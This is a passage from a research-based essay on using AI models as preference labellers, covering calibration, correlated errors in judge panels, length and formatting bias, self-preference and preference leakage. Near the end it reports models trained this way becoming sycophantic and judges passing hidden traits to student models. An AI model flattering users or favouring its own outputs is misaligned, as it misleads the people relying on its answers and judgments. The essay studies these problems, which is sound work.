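The correction divides every stopping point by T, with the same effect as choosing a smaller base for GPT-4's scores.

The labelled sample has to keep the minority's votes. Suppose every pair in the 0.95 group splits people 72 to 28, and the labeller picks the majority's favourite 95% of the time. On average, 0.95 × 0.72 + 0.05 × 0.28, or 70%, of individual votes agree with it. The labeller is perfectly calibrated against majorities (T is 1) but badly overconfident against individual votes (T is 3.5). *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that recalibrating on a labelled sample is the most useful practical step for improving judges' probabilities, but it uses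 one correct answer per pair. The result can be a confidence or a vote share, depending on where that answer comes from. A single vote from a randomly chosen person is enough to calibrate to vote shares on average, but a majority verdict is not.

*OSCAR* (2026) applies a slightly more flexible correction to preference votes. It predicts the human vote as σ(α₀ + α₁ × score gap), where the slope α₁ is equivalent to 1/T and the intercept α₀ can correct a constant lean towards one side. The researchers split 80 prompts into five parts and predicted the votes on each part after fitting α₀ and α₁ on the other four. For three ways of computing the scores, the loss was between 0.560 and 0.569, compared with 0.693 for always predicting 0.5.

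That loss is hard to judge without knowing how much people agree. If every pair split people 75 to 25, even a perfect forecaster of vote shares would have a loss of 0.562, because individual votes would still be unpredictable. If people agreed more than that, the same loss would mean that the forecasts were far from the actual vote shares. Telling these cases apart requires several votes on the same pair.

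### What recalibration cannot repair

Temperature scaling gives the same output for every pair with the same input probability. If the labeller reports 0.95 on one pair that splits people 90 to 10 and on another that splits them 50 to 50, both targets become 0.70. The average is right, but the VDPO margins are both 0.84 when they should be 2.20 and 0. Like the clamped labels in Constitutional AI, this correction limits the damage from false certainty but doesn't identify which preferences were strong. There is almost nothing to recalibrate when a judge's reasoning pushes nearly every probability to 0 or 1.

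A correction that preserves the order of a judge's scores cannot change which response the judge ranks first. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested such a correction on five judges. The correction made their scores match the reference values better overall but did not help them choose the best of several responses. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) matches the percentiles of a judge's scores to those of human ratings. This suits judges that use only part of a scale, but it also leaves the order unchanged.

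A single correction can also hide opposite errors. Suppose a labeller reports 0.80 both for longer responses that 50% of people prefer and for more accurate ones that 70% prefer. If the two kinds are equally common, the fitted correction changes both 0.80s to 0.60, and the model still learns to write responses that are too long and to give accuracy too little weight. The developer could fit a separate correction for length, but only after suspecting that length was the problem. A value of T fitted on one group of users or one kind of prompt may also be wrong for another.

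Identifying which pairs divide people requires changing the labeller. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains judges to produce distributions that match those of human ratings, which requires many items with several ratings each. Ni and colleagues similarly fine-tuned two small models on human vote shares. On hate speech, the better model's predicted disagreement had a correlation of 0.55 with the real disagreement, higher than that of any of the large language models. On HelpSteer2's preference pairs, neither small model's correlation was above 0.02.

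## Panels of models as voters

Recalibrating a single labeller cannot show which pairs divide people. Developers could instead copy human voting more closely by asking several models which response is better and giving each model one vote. If seven models choose the first response and two choose the second, developers can put the counts 7 and 2 directly into VPO's formula.

A panel's votes need to come from different models, because asking one model repeatedly adds little. Lee and colleagues found this with up to 16 samples per pair, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated Qwen3 votes. Models from different companies might make different mistakes.

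### Why independence matters

The classic argument for adding voters is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. If each voter has the same probability, above one half, of picking the better of two options, and voters err independently, the majority's accuracy rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. For example, if each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 90% with nine and about 98% with 25.

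A panel's majority vote is more accurate than its individual members only if they make different mistakes, so that correct votes can outnumber wrong ones. If nine models are each right 70% of the time and all make the same mistakes, the majority is also right 70% of the time.

Most real panels fall somewhere in between, and the effective number of votes measures where. Suppose each vote has variance s² and any two voters' errors have a correlation of φ. The average of k votes then has variance s²[1 + (k − 1)φ]/k, whereas the average of n independent votes has variance s²/n. Setting the two equal gives

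n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The panel counts as k votes when φ = 0 and as one vote when φ = 1. For any φ above zero, it cannot count as more than 1/φ votes, however many voters join.

| Correlation φ | 3 voters | 9 voters | 32 voters | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 32 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Condorcet's theorem is about finding the winner, but VPO also uses the size of the majority. If independent models each choose the majority's favourite 70% of the time on every pair, that favourite will get about 70% of their votes whether people split 95 to 5 or 55 to 45. To stand in for human votes, the models' votes also have to split on the pairs that divide people.

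### Nine judges worth two votes

Kohli measured φ for the ChaosNLI panel described in the previous section, which had nine models from seven families, counting a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of the 100 human annotators. On the 1,000 items from MNLI, one of ChaosNLI's sentence-inference parts, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The nine votes were therefore worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. The first five judges supply 90% of that, and adding more similar judges could not raise the total above about 2.6.

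Kohli also ran the panel on 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, where it was worth 1.99 votes. The last column of the table gives the simulated accuracy of judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
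| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by an amount well within chance. This comparison is slightly unfair to the panel, because a developer needs correct labels to find out which judge is best, and the best judge varies by task (Qwen3-32B on MNLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on RewardBench). Still, for six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points, even though that model was about as accurate as the others.

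Some overlap between errors is inevitable, since every judge is more likely to fail on a hard item. When the simulation accounted for this by sorting the items into three levels of difficulty, difficulty explained only 7% of the 22-point gap on MNLI. With ten levels, it explained 13.5%. The judges were all wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

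Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the sampling temperature left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking for written reasoning made the judges more alike, raising the correlation to 0.456. The effective number of votes fell to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Reasoning also tends to erase the uncertainty of a single judge.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

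*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlations between models that share a developer or a base architecture, and between models that are individually more accurate. In Kohli's panel, accuracy seems to matter more. Pairs from the same family had correlations only 0.047 higher than other pairs on MNLI, and 0.109 higher on RewardBench. The three most correlated pairs on MNLI each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.60). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.16.

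Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93, compared with 2.09 for an average set of seven judges from this panel. Picking one strong model per company, as most developers probably would, is therefore a poor way to get independent votes.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes did not help much either. Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's pattern of errors from the votes alone, and a method that weights judges by their accuracy on labelled items. At best they closed 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Dawid–Skene did worse than a plain majority on MNLI, perhaps because judges that share errors look reliable when compared with each other. A third method, which chooses weights to minimise correlated error, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI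 from 88.7% to 86.2%.

Better aggregation does fix one kind of failure, in which some judges break outright, for example by producing output that the software cannot read and records as a score of zero. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) studied such panels in *RoPoLL*, where the smallest of 13 judges failed this way on up to a third of multilingual prompts. One such judge can shift an average a long way. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores, can withstand bad scores from just under half of the panel. But it follows the majority, so it gives no protection when most judges share a bias.

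### How people would do

For comparison, Kohli estimated that panels of 10 people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. Kohli simulated these panels by drawing 10 labels at random from the 100 for each item and treating them as if the same 10 people had voted throughout. This method cannot capture the habits of real individuals, such as a group of annotators who all learned the same reading of the guidelines.

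The reference also favours people, because it is the majority view of the same 100 annotators who supply the simulated votes. An error that most of them shared would therefore count as correct. This does not matter if the aim is to predict human votes, but it makes the figure weak evidence of whether people are better judges.

Ten independent draws are worth fewer than six votes because some items are more contested than others. Nearly every voter agrees with the majority on an easy item and many do not on a contested one, so errors concentrate on the same items even when people vote independently. The same effect lowers the models' figure of 2.18. By the formula above, nine simulated people would be worth about 5.5 votes on MNLI, which is a fairer benchmark for nine models than nine votes, though the models still fall far short of it.

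### Larger and newer panels

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) at Amazon built a larger panel to check labels for online shopping. In *SynthAVE*, they gave seven models from different families three prompts each, for 21 judge configurations. Each judge decided whether a product's description supported a stated attribute, such as a laptop stand being silver. The average correlation between errors was 0.36, so the 21 votes were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Varying the model helped more than varying the prompt. Three families with one prompt each reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts.

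In contrast with Kohli's result, no single configuration beat this panel, which agreed with the final labels on 95.0% of 12,726 products. However, the panel had helped to set those labels. When its majority matched the data generator's intended label, as it did for 89% of products, the researchers accepted the label without an expert's review. Any single judge that disagreed with the majority on one of those products was therefore counted as wrong. An expert later checked 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12, so the labels are good, but the comparison between the panel and its members is still biased towards the panel.

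Newer models have given similar results. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the ChaosNLI test with 32 models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. By the same formula, the panel was worth 1.97 votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI.

Li and colleagues also measured how well the panel's vote share matches the human one, which is closer to what VPO needs. The average squared error of a random sample of m people shrinks in proportion to 1/m, so they could use the panel's squared error to calculate how many people would do equally well. The panel was equivalent to 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.75 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. In a test on the toxicity of online comments, a different set of 32 models was equivalent to only 1.5 people.

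On AlphaNLI, the closest of these to a preference task, the panel's share typically differed from the human share by about 0.16, judging by the squared error. Always answering 0.5 would have been off by about 0.41, because people lean strongly one way on most of these items. The panel's votes are therefore quite informative, even though its members are far from independent.

Panels of models are also cheaper than human voters. At Lambert's prices, 32 AI labels cost less than $0.32, while three or four human votes cost at least $3. But Li and colleagues project that even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people on the three datasets, so a developer who wants the precision of ten human votes cannot get it by adding models.

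Careful selection can make a small panel more useful than a large one. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and looked for swaps of one or two members that would make the panel more diverse without making it less accurate. The best swaps replaced judges ranked in the top six with judges ranked 15th or lower. In every case, these swaps improved the panel's match with human vote shares, increasing the number of human votes it was equivalent to by between 11% and 33%. On MNLI, five judges chosen this way were worth about 2.5 people, more than all 32 judges together. The researchers selected and tested these panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones. The search also requires human labels.

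### Panel votes in VPO's formula

With c = 1, a vote of 9 to 0 gives a target of (9 + 1)/(9 + 0 + 2), or 0.91. This treats the nine models as nine independent voters. An obvious correction is to multiply both counts by 2.18/9, so that they add up to the effective number of votes. The nine votes shrink to 2.18, and the target becomes

p = (2.18 + 1) / (2.18 + 0 + 2) = 3.18/4.18 = 0.76

| Panel vote | Target, plain counts | Target, scaled counts | VDPO margin, plain | VDPO margin, scaled |
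|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 2.30 | 1.16 |
| 8 to 1 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 1.50 | 0.86 |
| 6 to 3 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| 5 to 4 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Scaling the counts down is the same as raising c, here from 1 to about 4.1, as it is for Reddit votes that influence one another. The formula then gives suitably little weight to a small amount of evidence. The unanimous verdicts in Kohli's study show why this does not make the targets match human vote shares.

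All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and that answer matched the human majority on 90.9% of them. This accuracy is close to the plain target of 0.91 only by coincidence, because the target depends on the size of the panel. A unanimous vote gives a target of 0.86 with five judges and 0.97 with 32, but the accuracy of unanimous verdicts would not necessarily change with it.

The 90.9% figure is the chance that the panel has found the majority's favourite, not the share of people who prefer it. Suppose the panel is unanimous on a set of preference pairs and has this accuracy. If people split 75 to 25 on every pair, the panel's choice gets an average of 0.909 × 0.75 + 0.091 × 0.25, or 70%, of the human votes. If they split 95 to 5, it gets 87%. The correct target is therefore 0.70 in one case and 0.87 in the other, even though the nine votes, the correlation between errors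 and the accuracy are the same. The scaled target of 0.76 happens to lie between the two, but its calculation doesn't account for how divided people are.

The reliability of a unanimous vote also depends on the task. An expert checked 100 of the unanimous verdicts in SynthAVE and overturned none, although that panel too was worth fewer than three votes. SynthAVE's questions, such as whether a product description mentions a colour, are usually matters of fact, whereas a third of the items in Kohli's sample came from those on which people disagreed most. A developer has to collect human votes on some of the pairs that received a 9 to 0 vote to find out how reliable such a vote is.

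Scaling also treats the judges' errors as noise. The panel was wrong on 29 of the 319 unanimous items. Shrinking the counts for those items weakens the resulting push but leaves the target on the wrong side of one half.

### The case for panels

The usual argument for panels comes from *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). They combined three small models of the time, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, and compared the panel mainly with GPT-4, then the standard judge. The panel agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the cost. In one set of tests, the judges checked answers to factual questions against a reference answer. The table gives their agreement with human annotators as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

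| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

Kohli reconciles the two studies by describing this as a comparison with the average judge, which a panel should beat easily. That slightly understates the result, because the panel also beat its own best member on two of the three question sets, though only by 0.014 and 0.004. Its ranking of chatbots was closer to Chatbot Arena's human-vote ranking than any single judge's was (a correlation of 0.92, against 0.88 for the best member). However, much of GPT-4's deficit came from the prompt, since telling it not to overthink raised its score on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

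A better reason to use a panel is that developers rarely know in advance which judge will be best. Haiku was the best panel member on two of these datasets and Command R on the third, and a panel was close to the best judge on all three. Averaging across a panel also reduces the bias that models show towards their own answers, because this bias differs between judges. On one set of harder questions, models overrated their own answers, relative to human annotators, more than other judges did.

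Agreement between judges can also help select training data. Yin and Shi (ACL 2026) found that preferences shared by several judges train a model more efficiently. The developers of Olmo 3 and LLM-jp similarly avoid weak preferences when building their pairs.

*Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to single responses. Qwen3-8B rated 54,236 responses from Mistral 7B separately for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness, and the researchers kept only the 1,871 (3.4%) with uniformly high or uniformly low scores. They then trained Mistral on these responses with KTO, which needs only a label of good or bad for each response. The trained model scored 7.50 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.18 for a model trained on 1,871 responses selected for helpfulness alone and 7.25 for one trained on 20,000 ordinary examples. The method did not improve Llama 3.1 8B's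 MT-Bench score.

The three scores all come from the same model, so this is agreement between criteria more than between voters. The comparison may also be uneven, because KTO learns from both good and bad responses. The consensus set had a nearly equal mix of the two, while the helpfulness set consisted of the top-scoring responses.

Selecting by agreement also keeps cases where the judges agree for a bad reason. Mistral's score on mathematics questions fell from 6.45 to 5.70 after training on the consensus set. Yao and colleagues suggest that the conciseness judge may have penalised the long derivations these questions need, though the source data also contained few mathematics prompts.

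## Labeller biases and how training passes them on

A developer who relies on a single labeller gets that labeller's biases on every pair. Taking a vote among a panel of models cannot remove a bias that most of them share. The best-known bias is a preference for longer responses.

### Measuring length bias against human labels

A labeller that usually picks the longer response isn't necessarily biased, because longer responses often contain more of what the user asked for. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers in the first experiment of *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*. The answers came from Vicuna 7B, a small open model, which wrote 100 for each of three creative prompts, such as a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer when the difference in length was large, but the longer answers may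 have been better, so this result alone doesn't show that GPT-4 was biased.

The researchers therefore turned to a set of Anthropic's human labels. They had GPT-4 judge the same pairs of conversations as the annotators and measured its length bias as the difference between two error rates:

length bias = (error rate where the human chose the shorter response) − (error rate where the human chose the longer response)

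A labeller's bias towards longer responses can be scored as its error rate when humans chose the shorter response minus its error rate when they chose the longer one, where an error is any disagreement with the human label. For example, a labeller would score 0.33 if it contradicted 50% of the human choices of a shorter response but only 17% of the choices of a longer one. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

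This measure probably overstates the bias. Each pair has only one human label, and the annotators also tended to choose longer responses, so a vote for the shorter one is more likely to come from someone in the minority. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on every pair, and the majority prefers the longer response on 60% of pairs. A labeller that always picks the majority's favourite would disagree with 39% of the votes for shorter responses and 22% of the votes for longer ones. It would score 0.17 without any length bias of its own.

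### Length bias in current judges

Another approach is to change an answer's length while keeping its quality the same. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) built 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs where the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share where it preferred the shorter one.

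Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, instead measured the correlation between answer length and verdict on MT-Bench, where the answers also differ in quality. They tested 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's.

| Judge | Preference for expanded answers | Correlation of length with verdict, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
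| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

The highest correlation for any of the 21 judges was 0.010, so length bias has almost disappeared by this measure, but three of the five judges have a lot of it by Soumik's. With 50 pairs, the typical error in Soumik's scores is up to 0.14, so those for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are compatible with no bias. Length may sway these judges mainly when the answers are otherwise equal, which could explain why the two results differ. However, correlations this close to zero are hard to interpret, since even an unbiased judge should favour longer answers to the extent that they are better. Norman and colleagues also used only one set of judging instructions. Soumik's result is more worrying for soft targets, because pairs of equal quality should get a target near one half.

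Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, found that the bias depends heavily on the judge. They assembled answers to factual questions from true and false statements, and added clauses that sounded authoritative but had no content to about half of the answers. They then estimated how much these clauses raised each judge's log-odds of choosing an answer. The estimate was 1.78 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.98 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.46 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.14 for GPT-5.1 and 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it was −0.50, meaning the clauses made that judge less likely to choose an answer. The estimates are useful only for comparing judges with one another, and the one for Opus 4.8 comes from a single set of 30 answers. Still, the pattern is a problem for developers who need hundreds of thousands of labels, because the cheap judges they can afford are mostly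 the more biased ones.

The judges favour apparent substance more than length itself. In a separate test with pairs of equal quality, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated answer every time, but obvious filler counted against an answer. All of Soumik's judges nearly always preferred a complete answer to a truncated one.

Longer texts also tend to win when nobody has manipulated them. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 *Guardian* science articles. Four models, including GPT-5-mini, then compared the summaries, and one model did both jobs. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although winners and losers differed by only about 13 words on average. When the researchers held every summary to 10% of its article's length, the average difference fell to about one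 word and the longer summary won 57%. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that on one medical question-answering dataset, answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on average, after accounting for which model wrote them. Neither study compares these verdicts with human ones, so some of the advantage may be deserved.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of four judges but not in the fourth, Skywork. It points out that a developer who checks only a judge's overall agreement with people can miss such differences.

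### From one extra point to a longer model

Suppose people are evenly split on a pair, but the labeller gives the longer response one extra point for its length. Under the 2^score rule, a one-point lead makes the target for the longer response about 0.67. At the start of training, the push on the margin is 0.67 − 0.50 = 0.17 when it should be zero. The margin stops growing at 0.69. With a β of 0.1, this multiplies the model's odds of giving the longer response over the shorter one by 1,024.

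The table compares this bias with random errors of the same size by adding up the initial pushes towards length on 10,000 evenly split pairs. The bias always gives the extra point to the longer response, while random errors can give it to either one.

| Labels | Total push, point always for length | Typical total push, point at random |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 5,000 | 50 |
| Soft targets from 2^score | 1,667 | 17 |

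The total from random errors grows only with the square root of the number of pairs, while the total from a consistent bias grows in proportion to the number of pairs. Soft targets reduce both totals by a factor of three, so the bias remains 100 times as large as the noise. However, soft targets limit the margin, and hard labels do not.

Soft targets are less helpful when the bias makes the labeller confident. If the labeller adds three points for a much longer response, the target on a pair that would otherwise be evenly split is 0.89, and the initial push is 0.39. A pair with a real one-point difference in quality gets a push of 0.17. Hard labels would weight the two pairs equally, but soft targets give the biased pair more than twice the weight of the other. Geometric averaging has the same problem because its initial push is identical.

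The length bias also reverses close preferences. If 59% of people prefer the shorter response, it leads by half a point under the 2^score rule. A one-point bonus for length puts the longer response half a point ahead instead, with a target of 0.59 in its favour.

Collecting more AI labels does not remove the labeller's bias. Xu and colleagues show that a model fitted to the labeller's comparisons estimates each answer's quality plus its bonus, however many comparisons there are. A developer also cannot work out the size of the bonus from the comparisons. Removing a bonus of 0.69 for long answers and raising the quality of every long answer by 0.69 would leave the formula's predictions unchanged. A labeller that overrates long answers therefore looks the same as one that correctly recognises them as better. In the researchers' tests, 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about which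 was true. A developer can measure position bias by swapping the responses, but measuring length bias takes either human labels or versions of the same content at different lengths.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares two DPO runs on the same responses, one with labels that always favoured the larger model's response and one with labels from GPT-4o. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer on average. The researchers think GPT-4o's length bias is the likely cause, though the experiment doesn't rule out that GPT-4o was rewarding useful detail. Cho and colleagues also saw response lengths under VPO follow the lengths of the winners in pairs with large score gaps.

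Trusted labels can partly undo the harm from labeller bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) used a limited number of them to correct for a verbosity bias, which raised both measures of a summariser's quality from about 72% to between 74% and 75%.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text more than the text's quality justifies. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues tested this with summaries of news articles. According to *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), they provided early evidence that language models can recognise their own output and tend to choose it. They also found that self-recognition and self-preference were correlated.

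Bias towards a model's own answers is hard to measure because a good model should often prefer them. *UXBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, acting as judge, gave two other GPT models win rates of 76% to 83% against strong models from other companies, while Claude Opus 4.7 tended to mark Claude models down. Without an independent measure of quality, nobody can tell how much of GPT-5.2's preference was deserved. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) estimates the bias by taking the score a judge gives its own answers and subtracting a reference score that stands in for their true quality.

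Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even this is not enough, because a model that gets a question wrong is also likely to have trouble judging answers to it and may pick its own wrong answer by mistake. To separate such mistakes from self-preference, they took cases where the judge's own answer was the worse one and measured the probability that the judge chose it anyway. They then replaced that answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model, measured again, and counted only the difference as self-preference.

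The researchers used 16 models and nine datasets to repeat four earlier studies in this way, including the one by Panickssery and colleagues. On average, ordinary judging errors accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that the original methods would have measured. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The table shows some of the results on AlpacaEval's general instructions.

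| Judge | Probability of choosing own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | +22.9 points |

The smallest Qwen model chose almost at random, which the older methods would have counted as a strong preference for its own answers. The larger Qwen models chose their own worse answers less often, but a larger share of those choices reflected real self-preference. The correction therefore makes the measured bias much smaller on average, but it doesn't show that the bias disappears in better judges.

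These are fairly old models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges, including the newer Kimi K2.6, and found no significant self-preference after accounting for the quality of what they rated. Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw preference for its own work, but nearly every other judge rated that work highly too.

Self-preference often matters less for training labels than for rankings of models. The two responses in RLAIF usually come from the same model, so self-preference favours neither, as Saito and colleagues point out. But it can matter in datasets that mix responses from many models. In UltraFeedback, for example, GPT-4 scored its own responses along with those of other models. If it added one point to its own response, an equally good response from another model would get a target of only 0.33 against it.

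### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour a model trained on its answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They fine-tuned a separate "student" copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another.

The leakage score measures the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 62% of the time when GPT-4o is the judge, but only 38% of the time when Gemini is the judge. The average is 50%, and 62% is 24% higher. The final score is the average of this figure and the corresponding one for Gemini's student.

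| Judges compared | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The scores near zero do not show that GPT-4o and Llama are unbiased. If both judges favour the same style, they will agree about the students even if people would disagree with them. The score uses no human labels, so it also can't show which judge is closer to human opinion when two judges disagree.

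The judges did not seem to recognise their students' answers, identifying them about as well as guessing or worse. But 82% of the time, a small classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer, so the students had picked up distinctive traits from their teachers. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had a similar effect. Much of the leakage therefore seems to come from judges scoring familiar styles higher.

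Preference labels carried much less of this bias than written answers did. In another experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on text written by people. Mistral then wrote two responses to each prompt, GPT-4o or Gemini chose the better one, and the researchers trained Mistral on those choices with DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for fine-tuning on the judges' own answers. In the simple case above, 5.2% corresponds to win rates of about 53% and 47%.

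This gives a rough idea of how much to worry about experiments where related models label the data and judge the results. For students fine-tuned on written answers, the score fell to 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the same series as the teacher. Any inflation in the VPO experiments with GPT-4's scores was therefore probably a few points at most. But VDPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaFarm was also only three points, and some of that could be inflation.

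### Repeated rounds

Many developers repeat the process by having the trained model write new responses, having a labeller compare them, and training again. The effect on a bias depends partly on the reference model, from which DPO measures the margin. In the example with one extra point for length, the first round multiplies the odds of the longer response by 1,024. If the developer keeps the original SFT model as the reference, the target for the second round is still 1,024 times the original odds. If the trained model becomes the new reference, the margin starts again from zero, and the second round multiplies the odds by another 1,024, for a total of about a million.

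In practice the model soon stops writing short responses, so the odds on the original pairs no longer apply. But its new responses are longer on average and still vary in length, and the labeller again favours the longer ones. When the model labels its own responses, the bonus for length could also grow from round to round, if training on length-biased labels makes the model a more length-biased judge.

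Li and colleagues' results suggest that a bias can be passed on more than once. They trained a second student on data written by a student of one of the judges, not by the judge itself. The leakage score was 19.3% when the second student trained on the same prompts as the first and 22.3% when the prompts were different, only slightly below the 23.6% for direct students. This experiment used written answers, which pass on more of the bias than labels do. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found that preference labels alone can pass on a judge's trait to a student model even when the trait is unrelated to the task, and that a second round with the same judge sometimes strengthened it.

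### Human labels are biased too

Supporters of AI feedback can rightly point out that human labels have a length bias of their own. The annotators in Saito and colleagues' data tended to choose longer responses. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that after ordinary DPO on human labels from the MultiPref dataset, a model with 0.5 billion parameters wrote answers 96 tokens longer than its reference model's, and one with 8 billion wrote answers 68 tokens longer. The paper acknowledges that some of the extra length may have been useful.

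Experts also favour longer documents. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers compare legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three levels of quality. The lawyers preferred the higher-quality document, which was usually longer, 67% of the time. For 300 further comparisons, the researchers regenerated the lower-quality document to reverse which of the two was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the higher-quality documents' original advantage over chance was associated with length. They caution that this need not be a bias, since thorough legal work often takes more words.

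How much human bias matters depends on the developer's goal. If the goal is to predict how people would vote, their preference for longer answers is part of the target, and a labeller is wrong only where it favours length more than they do. Saito and colleagues take this view. If the goal is to give users better answers, human votes can also be wrong, and a labeller that matches them perfectly will pass on the same faults.

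AI judges seem to be much more biased by formatting than people are. Soumik had two people and five AI judges compare answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. The people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, but with only 30 pairs, chance could explain the difference from an even split. GPT-4o was close to them at 53%, while the other four judges chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time. If these rates held over many similar pairs, hard human labels would move the margin in favour of markdown towards 0.28, and labels from those four judges would move it towards between 1.0 and 3.5, depending on the judge.

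Human annotators tend to prefer responses that agree with them, which Lambert also counts as a bias, so training a model on their votes rewards it for flattering users. AI labels do not necessarily avoid this problem, since DPO made the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model more sycophantic without any human votes.

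## Correcting AI labels with a small set of human labels

A developer with a few hundred trusted human labels can measure how an AI labeller's choices differ from people's and correct for the difference when training on many more AI labels. The developer doesn't have to suspect a particular bias, such as length bias, in advance. Xia, Xia and colleagues present two such methods, DB-DPO and DIPO, in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*.

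### Subtracting the labeller's error

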